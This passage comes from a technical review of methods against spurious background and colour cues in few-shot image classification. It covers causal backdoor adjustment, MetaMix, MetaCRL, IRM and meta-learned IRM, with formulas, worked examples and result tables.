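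A weighted sum of the object parts' maps gives L_F, an estimate of where the object is, and the background parts give L_B in the same way. The loss compares these with a foreground mask M_F and a background mask M_B from an existing extraction program:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = \|L_F - M_F\| + \|L_B - M_B\|$$

Further penalties keep the parts sparse and different from one another. After this first stage, a teacher network receives the whole image while a student network receives only the estimated foreground, and a loss trains the student to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The method does not need masks for novel classes.

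On miniImageNet, DPViT scored 73.81% with one shot and 89.85% with five, compared with 72.15% and 87.61% for a similar transformer without the separation. With masks for only 10% of the training images, DPViT still scored 72.9% and 88.6%.

DPViT's effect on background reliance is clearer on ImageNet-9, the set of photographs with pasted backgrounds. When the new background came from a random class instead of the same class, accuracy fell by 9.8 points for the simpler transformer but by only 5.9 points for DPViT. Most of the improvement came from the teacher and student. Without their extra loss, accuracy still fell by 8.8 points, so giving object and background separate parts is apparently not enough to make the classifier ignore the background.

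This test uses the same nine classes in training and testing, so it doesn't show whether DPViT would resist a new pairing of class and background in a support set. Bhatt and colleagues also point out that a suitable foreground extractor may not exist for some images, such as those of tissue lesions.

### Adjusting for a common cause

All these methods change what the encoder learns or which part of an image it sees. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (*Interventional Few-Shot Learning*, 2020) instead change the classifier's prediction. They argue that knowledge from pretraining is a *confounder*, a common cause of two things that makes them appear related. In their example, most of the dogs in the support set stand on yellow grass, and the model mistakes a lion on yellow grass for a dog. An encoder is especially likely to make this mistake if it has learned to recognise grass and colour well but has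 never seen lions or dogs.

The remedy comes from causal inference. P(Y|X) is the probability of a label among images that happen to have the features X. P(Y|do(X)) is the probability if someone had set those features from outside, which breaks their link with the confounder. If *D* is the confounder and one can observe its values *d*, the *backdoor adjustment* gives

$$P(Y\mid do(X)) = \sum_d P(Y\mid X,d)\,P(d)$$

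Suppose half the photographs in a collection come from a savanna, where 90% show yellow grass and 80% show lions. The other half come from a park, where 10% show yellow grass and 20% show lions. Within each place, the grass is unrelated to the animal. Among all photographs with yellow grass, 74% show lions, because most of them come from the savanna. Causal adjustment instead weights each place's lion rate by its share of the whole collection, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%. The result is the same for photographs without yellow grass, so the grass no longer affects the prediction.

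The savanna and the park are the *strata* of the confounder. Pretrained knowledge has no such obvious divisions, so Yue and colleagues construct strata in three ways.

- The feature-wise version splits the encoder's output channels into equal sets, for example 512 channels into eight sets of 64. It makes a prediction from the active channels in each set and averages the eight.
- The class-wise version treats each pretraining class as a stratum. It takes the average features of every such class, weights them by the probability that the image belongs to that class, and appends their mean to the image's own features.
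- The combined version applies the feature-wise split to these extended features.

All three give every stratum the same weight, so P(d) is 1/8 for each of eight channel sets.

### Results on miniImageNet and MetaCoCo

Yue and colleagues found that the combined version, IFSL, improved every method they tried. Zhang and colleagues later tested it on MetaCoCo, their collection of photographs with labelled contexts. The table gives 5-way accuracy in per cent. The miniImageNet results use ResNet-10, and those for SIB come from the version that also learns from the unlabelled queries. MTL adapts pretrained features, and matching networks compare a query with the individual support images.

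| Method | Shots | miniImageNet | miniImageNet with IFSL | MetaCoCo | MetaCoCo with IFSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1 | 56.59 | 59.36 | 44.09 | 43.42 |
| MAML | 5 | 70.85 | 76.37 | 53.98 | 55.00 |
| MTL | 1 | 58.49 | 61.17 | 43.80 | 43.42 |
| MTL | 5 | 75.65 | 78.03 | 57.18 | 56.90 |
| Matching network | 1 | 61.05 | 62.64 | 43.72 | 44.11 |
| Matching network | 5 | 75.21 | 76.73 | 56.12 | 55.86 |
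| SIB | 1 | 67.10 | 68.85 | 48.43 | 47.97 |
| SIB | 5 | 78.88 | 80.32 | 58.53 | 58.41 |

IFSL improved all eight results on miniImageNet but only two on MetaCoCo. On MetaCoCo, only the two MAML results changed by more than the reported uncertainty of about half a point. MAML lost 0.7 points with one shot and gained one point with five, far less than its 5.5-point gain on miniImageNet. The large gains on miniImageNet therefore did not carry over to a dataset designed around spurious contexts. The comparison doesn't show whether IFSL narrows the accuracy gap, because Zhang and colleagues used random episodes.

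The miniImageNet gains may also have had little to do with confounding. With five shots, IFSL brought MAML to 76.37%, but a plain linear classifier on the same pretrained encoder scored 76.38%. IFSL may only have repaired a weakness of MAML on that encoder. With a larger encoder, IFSL raised MAML's accuracy by 4.8 points with one shot and 5.3 with five, but MAML's five-shot score was again slightly below the linear classifier's.

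Yue and colleagues also measured whether the models' predictions relied on the object, using a method that highlights the pixels with most influence on a prediction. For MAML with five shots, IFSL raised the score for how well these pixels fell within the object's bounding box only from 29.43% to 30.06%, while accuracy rose by more than five points. IFSL also helped at every level of similarity between query and support images, whereas removing a misleading background should help mainly when the two differ.

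### Why the adjustment may miss the cue

The savanna example works because its strata are the real common cause of grass and lions. The sets of 64 channels have no such connection to grass. Yue and colleagues group channels by their position in the encoder's output, so information about grass may well be spread over all eight sets. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (2020) raised this problem. The class-wise strata are no better suited, because base classes such as "unicycle" do not divide photographs by background. Luo and colleagues similarly object that the adjustment cannot identify which prior knowledge is harmful.

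The feature-wise version of the adjustment may achieve little, as the shape and colour example shows. Suppose shape is in one set and colour in the other, with a separate head fitted to each. On a query with the colour reversed, the shape head has a margin of a_s² and the colour head a margin of −a_c². The average of their probabilities for the correct class is above one half exactly when a_s² is greater than a_c². A single head fitted to both features is correct under the same condition, so the adjustment changes the model's confidence but none of its decisions.

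Using more sets can help if the cue is confined to a few of them. If colour completely dominates two of eight sets, the averaged prediction is still correct as long as the other six give the right class a probability above two-thirds. This is the usual benefit of averaging classifiers, and it disappears if colour dominates most of the sets.

A second NeurIPS reviewer objected that the intervention would not remove a correlation that comes from the choice of support images. If every lion in the support set stands on grass, for example, lions are linked to grass whatever the encoder learned in pretraining. The meta-review called the question of which confounding effects the method can resolve a valid concern.

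Even the correct strata would not solve this problem. Suppose every image had a label for its background, and the support set contained one bird on a branch and one squirrel on a lawn. The formula requires the probability of "bird" among images with lawns, but the only such image shows a squirrel. The support set has no birds on lawns or squirrels on branches, so information about those cases would have to come from the base classes or from an assumption.

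Other researchers have avoided the backdoor adjustment because of what it requires. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that one must identify the confounder explicitly. According to *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (2023), pretraining datasets are often too large to access and divide into strata. The main alternative is the *front-door adjustment*, which works through an intermediate variable and does not require anyone to observe the confounder. Lin and Lai (2022), in *Revisiting Few-Shot Learning from a Causal Perspective*, use the image's representation *z* as this variable:

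$$P(y\mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(z\mid x)\sum_{x'} P(y\mid x',z)\,P(x')$$

Here x′ ranges over other images, in practice those in the support set. *CausalFSFG* (2025) applies the same kind of adjustment to categories that differ only in fine detail.

Lin and Lai show that matching networks and prototypical networks are special cases of this formula, which they take to explain why those methods work. This could equally count against the adjustment as a remedy for shortcuts, because prototypical networks did much worse on SpurAudio's mismatched episodes and on FewSTAB's biased ones. A model that fits the formula can evidently still rely on a cue when x′ ranges over a handful of images that all contain it. Lin and Lai say that it would take further examples, such as a cat on grass, to stop grass from distinguishing the dogs.

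## Regularisation of the meta-learner

Regularisers discourage unwanted solutions by adding a term to the training loss or altering the training examples. They would be a convenient remedy for shortcuts, because most need neither cue labels nor a way to locate the object. However, most regularisers proposed for MAML target a different failure called memorisation.

### Memorisation and shortcut learning

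A meta-learner has memorised its training tasks if its starting parameters solve them without the support set. Let ŷ be the prediction for a query image *x*, *D* the support set and θ the starting parameters. Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as

$$I(\hat{y};\, D \mid x, \theta) = 0$$

The mutual information *I* measures how much information the support set provides about the prediction beyond what the image and the starting parameters provide. When it is zero, the prediction does not depend on the support set.

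In one test, a network must predict how far an object in a greyscale image has turned from a reference pose, which differs from object to object. The network is meant to work out the reference pose from the support set. But with only 50 training objects, it can instead learn to recognise each one and recall its reference pose, and it then fails on new objects.

A model with a shortcut uses the support set but learns the wrong feature from it, which the definition of memorisation does not capture. In the shape and colour example with random labels, an encoder with a_c = 1.5 labels a red query "class 1" in half of the episodes and "class 2" in the other half, depending entirely on the support set. The mutual information is therefore one bit, the maximum for two classes. An encoder with a_c = 0.5 follows shape instead of colour, and its mutual information is also one bit.

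Memorisation and shortcut learning also need different tests. Comparing accuracy before and after the inner loop reveals memorisation, because a network that does not use the support set gains no accuracy from adapting to it. A shortcut shows up as a difference in accuracy between matched and mismatched episodes.

### The information penalty

Yin and colleagues discourage memorisation by limiting how much information the network can use without adapting. In one version, the encoder turns a query image into a noisy feature vector *z*, and the outer loop minimises

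$$L_{\text{query}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x, \theta)\,\|\, r(z)\big)$$

Here *q* is the distribution of the noisy features for this image, *r* is a fixed distribution shared by all images, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is large when the features contain a lot of information about the image. If they contain less, the network has to get more of the answer from the support set.

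The other version applies the penalty to weights:

$$L_{\text{query}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\, r(\theta)\big)$$

In this formula, θ stands only for the weights that the inner loop leaves unchanged. The penalty discourages storing information about the training tasks in these weights and does not apply to the adapted weights.

Yin and colleagues tested the penalty on miniImageNet, giving each class the same label in every training episode. It raised 5-way one-shot accuracy from 26.3% to 43.6%. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation*, measured a much smaller gain on the same kind of task, from 32.93% to 35.00%.

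The penalty is not designed to prevent shortcuts. It applies equally to each bit of information, whether about colour or shape, and so favours whichever lowers the query loss more per bit. If shape takes more features to represent, a tighter limit could make the encoder depend more on colour.

### Mixing support and query images

Yao and colleagues proposed MetaMix, which changes the examples in the outer loop. It runs the inner loop as usual, then blends each query image with a support image:

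$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda f(x_{\text{support}}) + (1-\lambda) f(x_{\text{query}}), \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_{\text{support}} + (1-\lambda) y_{\text{query}}$$

The function *f* returns the raw image or the output of a randomly chosen layer of the adapted network, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.6, a support image of a bird and a query image of a squirrel become a mixture labelled "60% bird, 40% squirrel". The outer loop then lowers the loss on the mixtures instead of the original queries.

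For classification, Yao and colleagues add Channel Shuffle. It replaces a random subset of one class's feature channels with those of another class but keeps the original label. The same channels change in the support and query sets, so each episode contains slightly new classes.

MetaMix targets both memorisation and what Yao and colleagues call *learner overfitting*, in which the model adapts well to training tasks but badly to new ones. A shortcut that works only for the base classes could be one cause of learner overfitting. On miniImageNet with fixed labels, MetaMix with Channel Shuffle raised MAML's one-shot accuracy from 32.93% to 39.26%, a larger gain than the information penalty gave. Ordinary weight decay raised it only to 33.19%.

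Part of this benefit may come simply from more varied data. In a test on predicting drug activity, the average squared correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.367 without mixing, 0.388 when queries were mixed only with other queries, and 0.413 with MetaMix. Nearly half of the gain therefore came without mixing in the support set.

The theoretical guarantee against memorisation is also weaker than it looks. Yao and colleagues prove that mixing makes predictions depend more on the support set, by an amount equal to the uncertainty about the support labels given the starting parameters. They argue that this uncertainty is hardly ever zero. But if a network has completely memorised its training tasks, its starting parameters already determine those labels, so the guaranteed increase is zero.

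MetaMix does not break a link between class and cue. If every bird in both the support and query sets is on a branch and every squirrel is on a lawn, a 60:40 mixture of bird and squirrel is also a 60:40 mixture of branch and lawn. Channel Shuffle may pair the birds with a lawn instead, but the new pairing holds in both sets.

Mixing could weaken training on mismatched episodes. Suppose colour always matches the class in the support set but is balanced in the query set. On average, half of each mixture comes from a support image, so colour again tends to agree with the label. Yao and colleagues did not test mixing on mismatched episodes.

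### Task confounders

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning*, address a problem closer to shortcut learning. They argue that a feature that matters for one training task can gain weight in another where it is irrelevant, and call such features *task confounders*.

They start by measuring whether learning one task helps or harms another. For tasks *i* and *j*, the procedure is:

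1. Adapt the current model to the support set of task *i*, then to that of task *j*.
2. Adapt another copy of the current model to the support set of task *j* alone.
3. Divide the first copy's loss on the query set of task *j* by the second copy's loss:

$$R_{i,j} = \frac{L_{\text{query},j}(\text{adapted to } i \text{, then } j)}{L_{\text{query},j}(\text{adapted to } j \text{ only})}$$

A ratio R below 1 means that task *i* helped with task *j*, and a ratio above 1 means that it did harm, called *negative transfer*. Wang and colleagues measured R for MAML with 300 training tasks and 100 test tasks from miniImageNet. Negative transfer became less common as training went on but did not disappear. It also occurred with ANIL and prototypical networks, and when the model learned several training tasks together.

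However, negative transfer can occur without a spurious correlation. In the shape and colour example, suppose the encoder represents only shape and both tasks use the same two shapes. R is 0.62 if the tasks give the shapes the same labels. If the labels are opposite, R is 1.56, because the first step moves the head in the wrong direction and the second only partly corrects it. Since episodes normally assign labels at random, some negative transfer should occur even in a model with no irrelevant features.

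### The theorem and its premises

Wang and colleagues explain negative transfer with a theorem about two tasks that each have two classes. Its assumptions are as follows.

- The labels Y_i and Y_j are +1 or −1, each equally often.
- Each task has its own features, A_i and A_j, with no overlap. These follow normal distributions with means Y_iμ_i and Y_jμ_j and variances σ_i² and σ_j².
- The two labels agree with probability *p*.
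- The classifier for each task receives both sets of features.

Write b_i for μ_i·A_i/σ_i², the evidence from the task's own features, and b_j for the corresponding evidence about the other task. Bayes' rule then gives the best classifier for task *i*:

$$\log\frac{P(Y_i=1\mid A_i,A_j)}{P(Y_i=-1\mid A_i,A_j)} = 2b_i + \log\frac{p\,e^{b_j}+(1-p)\,e^{-b_j}}{(1-p)\,e^{b_j}+p\,e^{-b_j}}$$

The second term is zero when *p* is one half. For any other value of *p*, the best classifier also uses the features of the other task. If *p* is 0.9 and those features clearly reveal the other label, they contribute log 9, or about 2.2, to the total. Using these features improves predictions as long as *p* stays the same, but worsens them if the relation between the labels reverses.

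Another claim in the theorem is that the classifier gives weight to the other task's features when *p* is one half and training data are limited. The proof does not establish this, because it shows only that the ideal classifier ignores those features. A classifier fitted to a small sample would probably still give them some weight by chance.

The theorem closely follows an earlier result for *multi-task learning*, where one network solves several tasks at once. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a network that must recognise both cows and scenes. The network has to represent pastures for the scene task and may then use them to recognise cows. Hu and colleagues confirmed the effect on images of two digits, with one task per digit. Learning the tasks together lowered validation accuracy from 87.4%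 to 84.6% and raised the share of the model's sensitivity that went to the wrong digit from 26.1% to 32.8%.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, every image has a label for both tasks, which is not normally true of few-shot image tasks. If one episode contains birds and squirrels and another contains vases and bowls, a photograph of a bird has no label for the second task. The probability that its two labels agree is then undefined, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem also conflicts with their own causal model, in which the images of task *i* do not depend on the features specific to task *j*. Under that model, a classifier could not read those features from the images.

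The assumptions are more reasonable for episodes built from CelebA's face attributes, because every image has labels for both hair colour and gender, and the two are correlated.

The argument also holds in a weaker form when the two tasks have unrelated labels. An encoder that learned to represent redness to recognise ripe tomatoes may use it again to identify cars in an episode where only the cars happen to be red.

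### How MetaCRL selects features

Wang and colleagues propose MetaCRL, which adds two learned parts to MAML or a similar method. The *factor matrix* Ξ converts the encoder's features g(x) into a list of factors, Ξᵀg(x), that should ideally correspond to separate properties such as colour and shape. The *grouping function*, a small network, gives each factor a weight for the current task. If x̄ is the average of all the images in the task, the head receives

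$$\text{Norm}\big[f_{\text{group}}(\Xi^\top g(\bar{x}))\big] \odot \Xi^\top g(x)$$

Norm turns the weights into probabilities, and ⊙ multiplies each factor by its weight. In the shape and colour example, a low weight on colour would shrink a_c and so protect the model against the shortcut.

Two penalties control these parts. The first sums the inner products of all pairs of columns in Ξ and is meant to make the columns perpendicular, so that each represents something different. As printed, it does not quite do this, because two columns pointing in opposite directions have a negative inner product, which lowers the penalty further. Hu and colleagues avoid this in their method by squaring the correlations between features. The second penalty encourages each task to use few factors and different tasks to use different ones.

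MetaCRL updates its parts in turn:

1. Keep Ξ and the grouping function fixed, and run MAML's inner and outer loops on the weighted factors.
2. Keep the network fixed, and make a trial update of Ξ and the grouping function to lower the loss on the support sets.
3. Measure the loss of the trial versions on the query sets, and update the original Ξ and grouping function to lower it.

Wang and colleagues argue that the last two steps select causal features, because a causal feature should work in both the support and query sets. They borrow this idea from objectives for learning invariant features, such as invariant risk minimisation. But a systematic cue also works in both sets, so MetaCRL's updates would reinforce it, as MAML's outer loop does.

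The grouping function is also poorly suited to detecting a spurious cue, because it receives one average image for the whole task. Averaging blurs the outlines of objects but preserves overall colour. It also removes information about which class appeared with which background. Birds on branches and squirrels on lawns would give much the same average as birds on lawns and squirrels on branches.

### MetaCRL's results and the low baseline

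The next table gives percentage accuracy on 5-way miniImageNet from Wang and colleagues' comparison. *The Role of Deconfounding in Meta-learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes memorisation in causal terms and introduces Dropout-Bins. This method uses dropout to sample several versions of what the model has learned across tasks, and groups that knowledge into bins.

| Method | 1-shot | 5-shot |
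|---|---|---|
| MAML | 33.16 | 51.95 |
| MAML with information penalty | 35.01 | 55.06 |
| MAML with MetaMix | 38.97 | 58.96 |
| MAML with Dropout-Bins | 39.66 | 59.32 |
| MAML with MetaCRL | 41.55 | 60.01 |

MetaCRL raises one-shot accuracy by 8.4 points, but it beats Dropout-Bins by only 1.9 points, and each one-shot score has an uncertainty of about 1.7 points.

The MAML baseline is more than 15 points below the 48.70% that Finn and colleagues reported for one-shot miniImageNet. The appendix on MetaCRL describes the encoder, the optimiser and the data split but does not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the comparison uses fixed labels. The five-shot figures for MAML and MetaMix are identical, including the margins of error, to those of Yao and colleagues, who used fixed labels to make memorisation more severe. Their matching MetaMix figure includes Channel Shuffle.

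Fixed labels make the training tasks much less useful. If each class always has the same one of five labels, the 64 base classes of miniImageNet fall into five groups of 12 or 13. Each episode draws one class from every group, so the network can solve every training task by learning which group an image belongs to, without ever distinguishing two classes in the same group. Assigning labels at random in each episode would remove that solution and probably help MAML more than any method in the table.

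MetaCRL's gain may come mostly from reducing memorisation. Adding MetaMix to it raised one-shot accuracy by only 0.02 points, which suggests that both methods fix much the same problem. If MetaMix reduced memorisation and MetaCRL removed shortcuts, their benefits should add up. In the full results, MetaCRL also gained only 1.2 points with prototypical networks, which have no trained head in which to store fixed labels. However, it gained only 3.6 points with ANIL, which does have one.

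Wang and colleagues also tested MetaCRL on TC, a set of 300 tasks chosen because they had shown negative transfer. MetaCRL improved MAML's accuracy by 4.12 points on this set, compared with 0.42 points for MetaMix. Choosing tasks on which MAML had done badly could favour any alternative, but MetaMix had the same advantage and improved accuracy very little. MetaCRL therefore seems to reduce interference between tasks.

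None of the tests changes the background or colour between the support and query sets, so MetaCRL's effect on the accuracy gap is unknown. Some of its gains cannot involve these cues. For example, it reduced MAML's mean squared error from 0.593 to 0.440 when fitting noisy sine waves from five points.

### Using the relations between tasks

In the later paper *Rethinking Meta-Learning from a Learning Lens*, Wang and colleagues again consider two tasks with two classes each, but their theorem states that a classifier does better if it gives some weight to the other task's features. The benefit grows as the two tasks become more similar. The resulting method, TRLearner, estimates how similar the training tasks are and adds a penalty that encourages the adapted models to behave alike on similar tasks.

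Both papers can be right, because features shared between tasks help when their relation to the label stays the same and hurt when it changes. But TRLearner estimates task similarity from the images, so a bird task and a monkey task might look similar mainly because both contain branches. The penalty could then reinforce the use of branches. The TRLearner paper includes the colour of webbed feet among the important features for recognising ducks, so it does not aim to remove colour in general.

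Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski (2026), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings*, instead try to measure similarity in what causes the outcome. Each task *t* has a vector z_t, its *causal embedding*, which summarises estimates of which variables affect the outcome and how. The model then starts each task from a different place:

$$\phi_t \mid z_t, \theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta + W z_t,\; \sigma^2 I)$$

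Here φ_t are the parameters for the task, θ is the shared starting point, and *W* is a learned matrix that turns the embedding into a shift. Tasks with similar causes therefore start from similar parameters. If *W* is zero, all tasks share one starting point, much as in MAML.

For a new task, an expert provides the embedding by answering questions such as whether a new disease is more like asthma or a heart attack. The expert does not need to see the new data. Mäkinen and colleagues prove that the method causes no more negative transfer than a model with one shared starting point under certain conditions, mainly that the errors in the embedding are small compared with the distance between the new task and the average training task.

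In simulations, MAML became less accurate as the new tasks moved further from the training tasks, while the causal method stayed close to the accuracy it reached with the true embeddings. Embeddings based on correlations did best when the new tasks resembled the training tasks but lost that advantage as the tasks diverged, as is usual for a spurious cue. Causal embeddings were not the only way to improve on MAML, since deep kernel transfer also did well throughout the simulations without them.

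The advantage over MAML was less consistent on medical records from the UK Biobank. For heart attack prediction, Mäkinen and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.

| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| No transfer from other diseases | 0.704 |
| MAML | 0.701 |
| Causal embedding inferred from a simulated expert | 0.693 |
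| Causal embedding taken from a larger reference dataset | 0.714 |

The causal method beat MAML only when it received the better embedding. The simulated expert did help with two respiratory diseases, which were further from the training tasks.

These experiments test a change in the causes of disease rather than a new pairing of class and background. A similar starting point might help an image model classify birds by their beaks rather than by nearby branches when either feature would fit the support set. But researchers would first have to build embeddings that separate the properties of animals from those of their surroundings.

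### When regularisation suppresses the right feature

A regulariser that penalises all features may weaken the ones that define the class as well as the spurious ones. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyses this problem for linear classifiers whose inputs are known concepts that cause the label, unidentified causes, and shortcuts. The unidentified causes and the shortcuts come from the same pretrained encoder, so the penalty cannot target the shortcuts alone.

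Hong and colleagues show that an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, can make a shortcut stronger. The penalty favours solutions with few non-zero weights, so if a cause and a shortcut are perfectly correlated, it may keep the shortcut and drop the cause. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, reduces the weight on shortcuts but also weakens the unidentified causes.

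If every bird in a support set is on a branch and every squirrel is on a lawn, the background predicts the class perfectly, so a penalty on the classification head could keep the background feature instead of one that describes the animal.

A penalty in the outer loop can also remove the wrong feature. In the shape and colour example, let the outer loop choose both amplitudes, and add λ(a_s² + a_c²/4) to the query loss. Colour then costs a quarter as much as shape, which represents a feature that is easier to amplify. If 90% of queries keep the colour pairing, the best amplitudes are:

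| Penalty strength λ | Best a_s² | Best a_c² | Margin if colour is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.40 | 0.93 | 1.47 |
| 0.10 | 1.55 | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.20 | −0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.46 | −1.10 |

With a weak penalty, the model classifies every query correctly. A stronger penalty makes it shift from shape to colour, so it misclassifies the reversed queries. At λ = 0.225, it no longer uses shape at all.

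Hong and colleagues also derive conditions under which regularisation removes a shortcut completely. They consider one known concept *C*, one unidentified cause *U* and a shortcut S = δ_cC + δ_uU, where both causes increase the label. For a positive δ_c, the conditions are:

- **L1:** δ_c + δ_u must be at most 1. Otherwise, one unit of weight on the shortcut replaces more than one unit on the two causes, so the penalty favours the shortcut.
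- **L2:** δ_u must be sufficiently negative. If the shortcut increases with both causes, L2 cannot remove it completely.
- **Penalties based on causal effects:** the estimated effect of the shortcut on the label must be close to zero, so that its weight receives a very large penalty.

Hong and colleagues recommend rescaling all variables to the same variance, which they say makes δ_c + δ_u equal to 1 and so satisfies the L1 condition. The sum is 1 only if the two causes are perfectly correlated or the shortcut depends on just one of them. If the causes are uncorrelated and contribute equally, each δ is 0.71 and the sum is 1.41, so the condition fails. This agrees with their simulation on rescaled data, in which L1 shifted the weight of the unidentified causes onto a shortcut correlated with them.

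In Hong and colleagues' simulations with a linear model, all the penalties worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts. When the shortcut was correlated with unidentified causes or directly with the label, only the penalty based on causal effects worked, and the simulations supplied it with an accurate estimate of the shortcut's effect. Replacing the linear model with a neural network made the problem harder even when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts.

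The penalty's strength also mattered on real data. On coloured digits, a suitable strength largely removed the reliance on colour. On a language task where negation words were the shortcut, strengths above 0.01 reduced the reliance but also made predictions worse. Choosing the strength therefore requires validation data in which the cue does not predict the label. Wang and colleagues tuned MetaCRL's penalties on ordinary validation tasks, where a model that relies on a spurious cue can still score well.

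## Objectives that seek invariant features

Unlike a penalty on all weights, a penalty on unstable features can distinguish a beak from a branch, provided that the training images come in groups, called *environments*. Suppose the groups are countries, and a branch appears in 80% of bird photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. The beak identifies a bird equally well in both, but the branch is more reliable in the second. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a training objective, IRM, that uses these differences to remove unstable cues. MetaCRL's selection of causal features borrows from this idea.

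### One classifier for every environment

Let Φ be the encoder, *w* the classifier that takes its features as input, and Rᵉ the loss in environment *e*. IRM solves the constrained problem

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The constraint requires a single classifier to be the best one in every environment, given the encoder's features. If the features include the branch, the best classifier for the second country gives it more weight than the best one for the first, so no classifier meets the constraint. For the usual losses, the constraint requires images with the same features to have the same average label in every environment. An encoder that ignores the image can also satisfy it, so the objective still includes the ordinary loss.

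This problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraints with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \left[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

Here Φ outputs the prediction, and *w* is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The derivative is zero when making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not lower the loss in that environment. The strength λ sets how much invariance matters compared with accuracy.

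### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a modified set of handwritten digits. They built it as follows.

1. Give the digits 0–4 the label 0 and the digits 5–9 the label 1.
2. Flip 25% of the labels at random.
3. Colour each digit red or green to match its final label, except in a share of cases that depends on the environment: 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test.

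A model that recognises every digit is right only 75% of the time, because a quarter of the labels have been flipped. The colour follows the label after the flip, so the label noise does not weaken the link between colour and label.

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training pools the two training environments, where colour is right 85% of the time, and so favours it.

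The IRMv1 penalty favours the digit. Take a model that outputs *c* for one colour and −*c* for the other, and let *q* be the share of images in which colour matches the label. With logistic loss, the derivative in the penalty is

$$c\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-c}} - q\right)$$

The fraction is the model's confidence in its answer, so the derivative is zero when that confidence equals the actual accuracy. On the pooled data, the best colour rule has *c* = 1.73 and is 85% confident. This confidence is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, so the derivatives are 0.087 and −0.087. A digit rule with 75% confidence is calibrated in both, so its penalty is zero.

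The digit rule's total loss is 0.28 higher than the colour rule's, while the colour rule's squared derivatives add up to only 0.015, so λ must reach about 20 before the digit rule beats every rule based on colour alone.

With a small neural network, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.0% in the test, so IRMv1 recovered most of the test accuracy that ordinary training lost by relying on colour.

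However, these figures depend on a favourable choice of settings. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1, including λ, partly by test accuracy. With random settings and a squared loss, IRMv1 still did much better in the test than ordinary training. But when Kamath and colleagues picked the model that did best on the training objective, its test loss was notably higher than that of a model that always outputs zero. They know of no principled way to choose λ.

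### Invariance in MAML's two loops

Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, replace the penalty with MAML's two loops. The inner loop adapts the network to one environment, and the outer loop scores the adapted copy on the others:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla R^{e_i}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\nabla\Big[\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i} R^{e_j}(\theta_i') + \lambda\,\text{SD}\Big]$$

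SD is the standard deviation of the outer-loop losses, so the last term encourages the network to do equally well in every environment.

Chew and Wang's approximation for small inner steps helps explain why this works. Its last term here is −α∇R^{e_i}·∇R^{e_j}. For the pooled colour rule, the derivatives are 0.087 and −0.087. Their product is negative, so the term adds a penalty. If both loops used the same environment, the product would be a square, so the term would reward the colour rule instead.

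Bae and colleagues tested both arrangements on Colored MNIST. The table gives accuracy when the colours are reversed.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.4 |
| IRMv1 | 66.9 |
| Meta-learned IRM | 70.4 |
| Meta-learned IRM without the SD term | 64.2 |
| Meta-learned IRM without second derivatives | 59.1 |
| Meta-learned IRM with the same environment in both loops | 13.6 |

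The drop from 70.4% to 13.6% is the best evidence so far that MAML's two loops can remove a spurious cue, but only if the cue is more reliable in one loop's data than in the other's. The difference can be small. Colour matched the label in 80% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, so it did not have to be made uninformative, as balanced query sets make it.

Second derivatives also matter much more here than on miniImageNet, where Finn and colleagues lost almost no accuracy by leaving them out. For a small inner step, omitting them halves the effect of the gradient product on the update, so training does less to reduce the network's reliance on colour.

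Meta-learned IRM is not a few-shot method, because training and testing use the same two classes, each training environment has 25,000 images, and the network does not adapt to the test environment. But it needs less data than IRMv1. With 12,500 images per environment, its accuracy fell only to 68.3%, while IRMv1's fell to 58.5%. On five-class and ten-class versions of the task, it scored 74.0% and 73.4%, while IRMv1 scored 62.0% and 58.6%.

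### More cues than environments

Two training environments can be enough to expose one unstable cue, but may not be enough when there are two. Bae and colleagues added a second cue to Colored MNIST, a small patch in one corner or another. In the first environment, colour did not match the label in 10% of images and the patch did not match in 20%. In the second, these percentages were swapped. When the test reversed both cues, IRMv1 scored only 13.4%.

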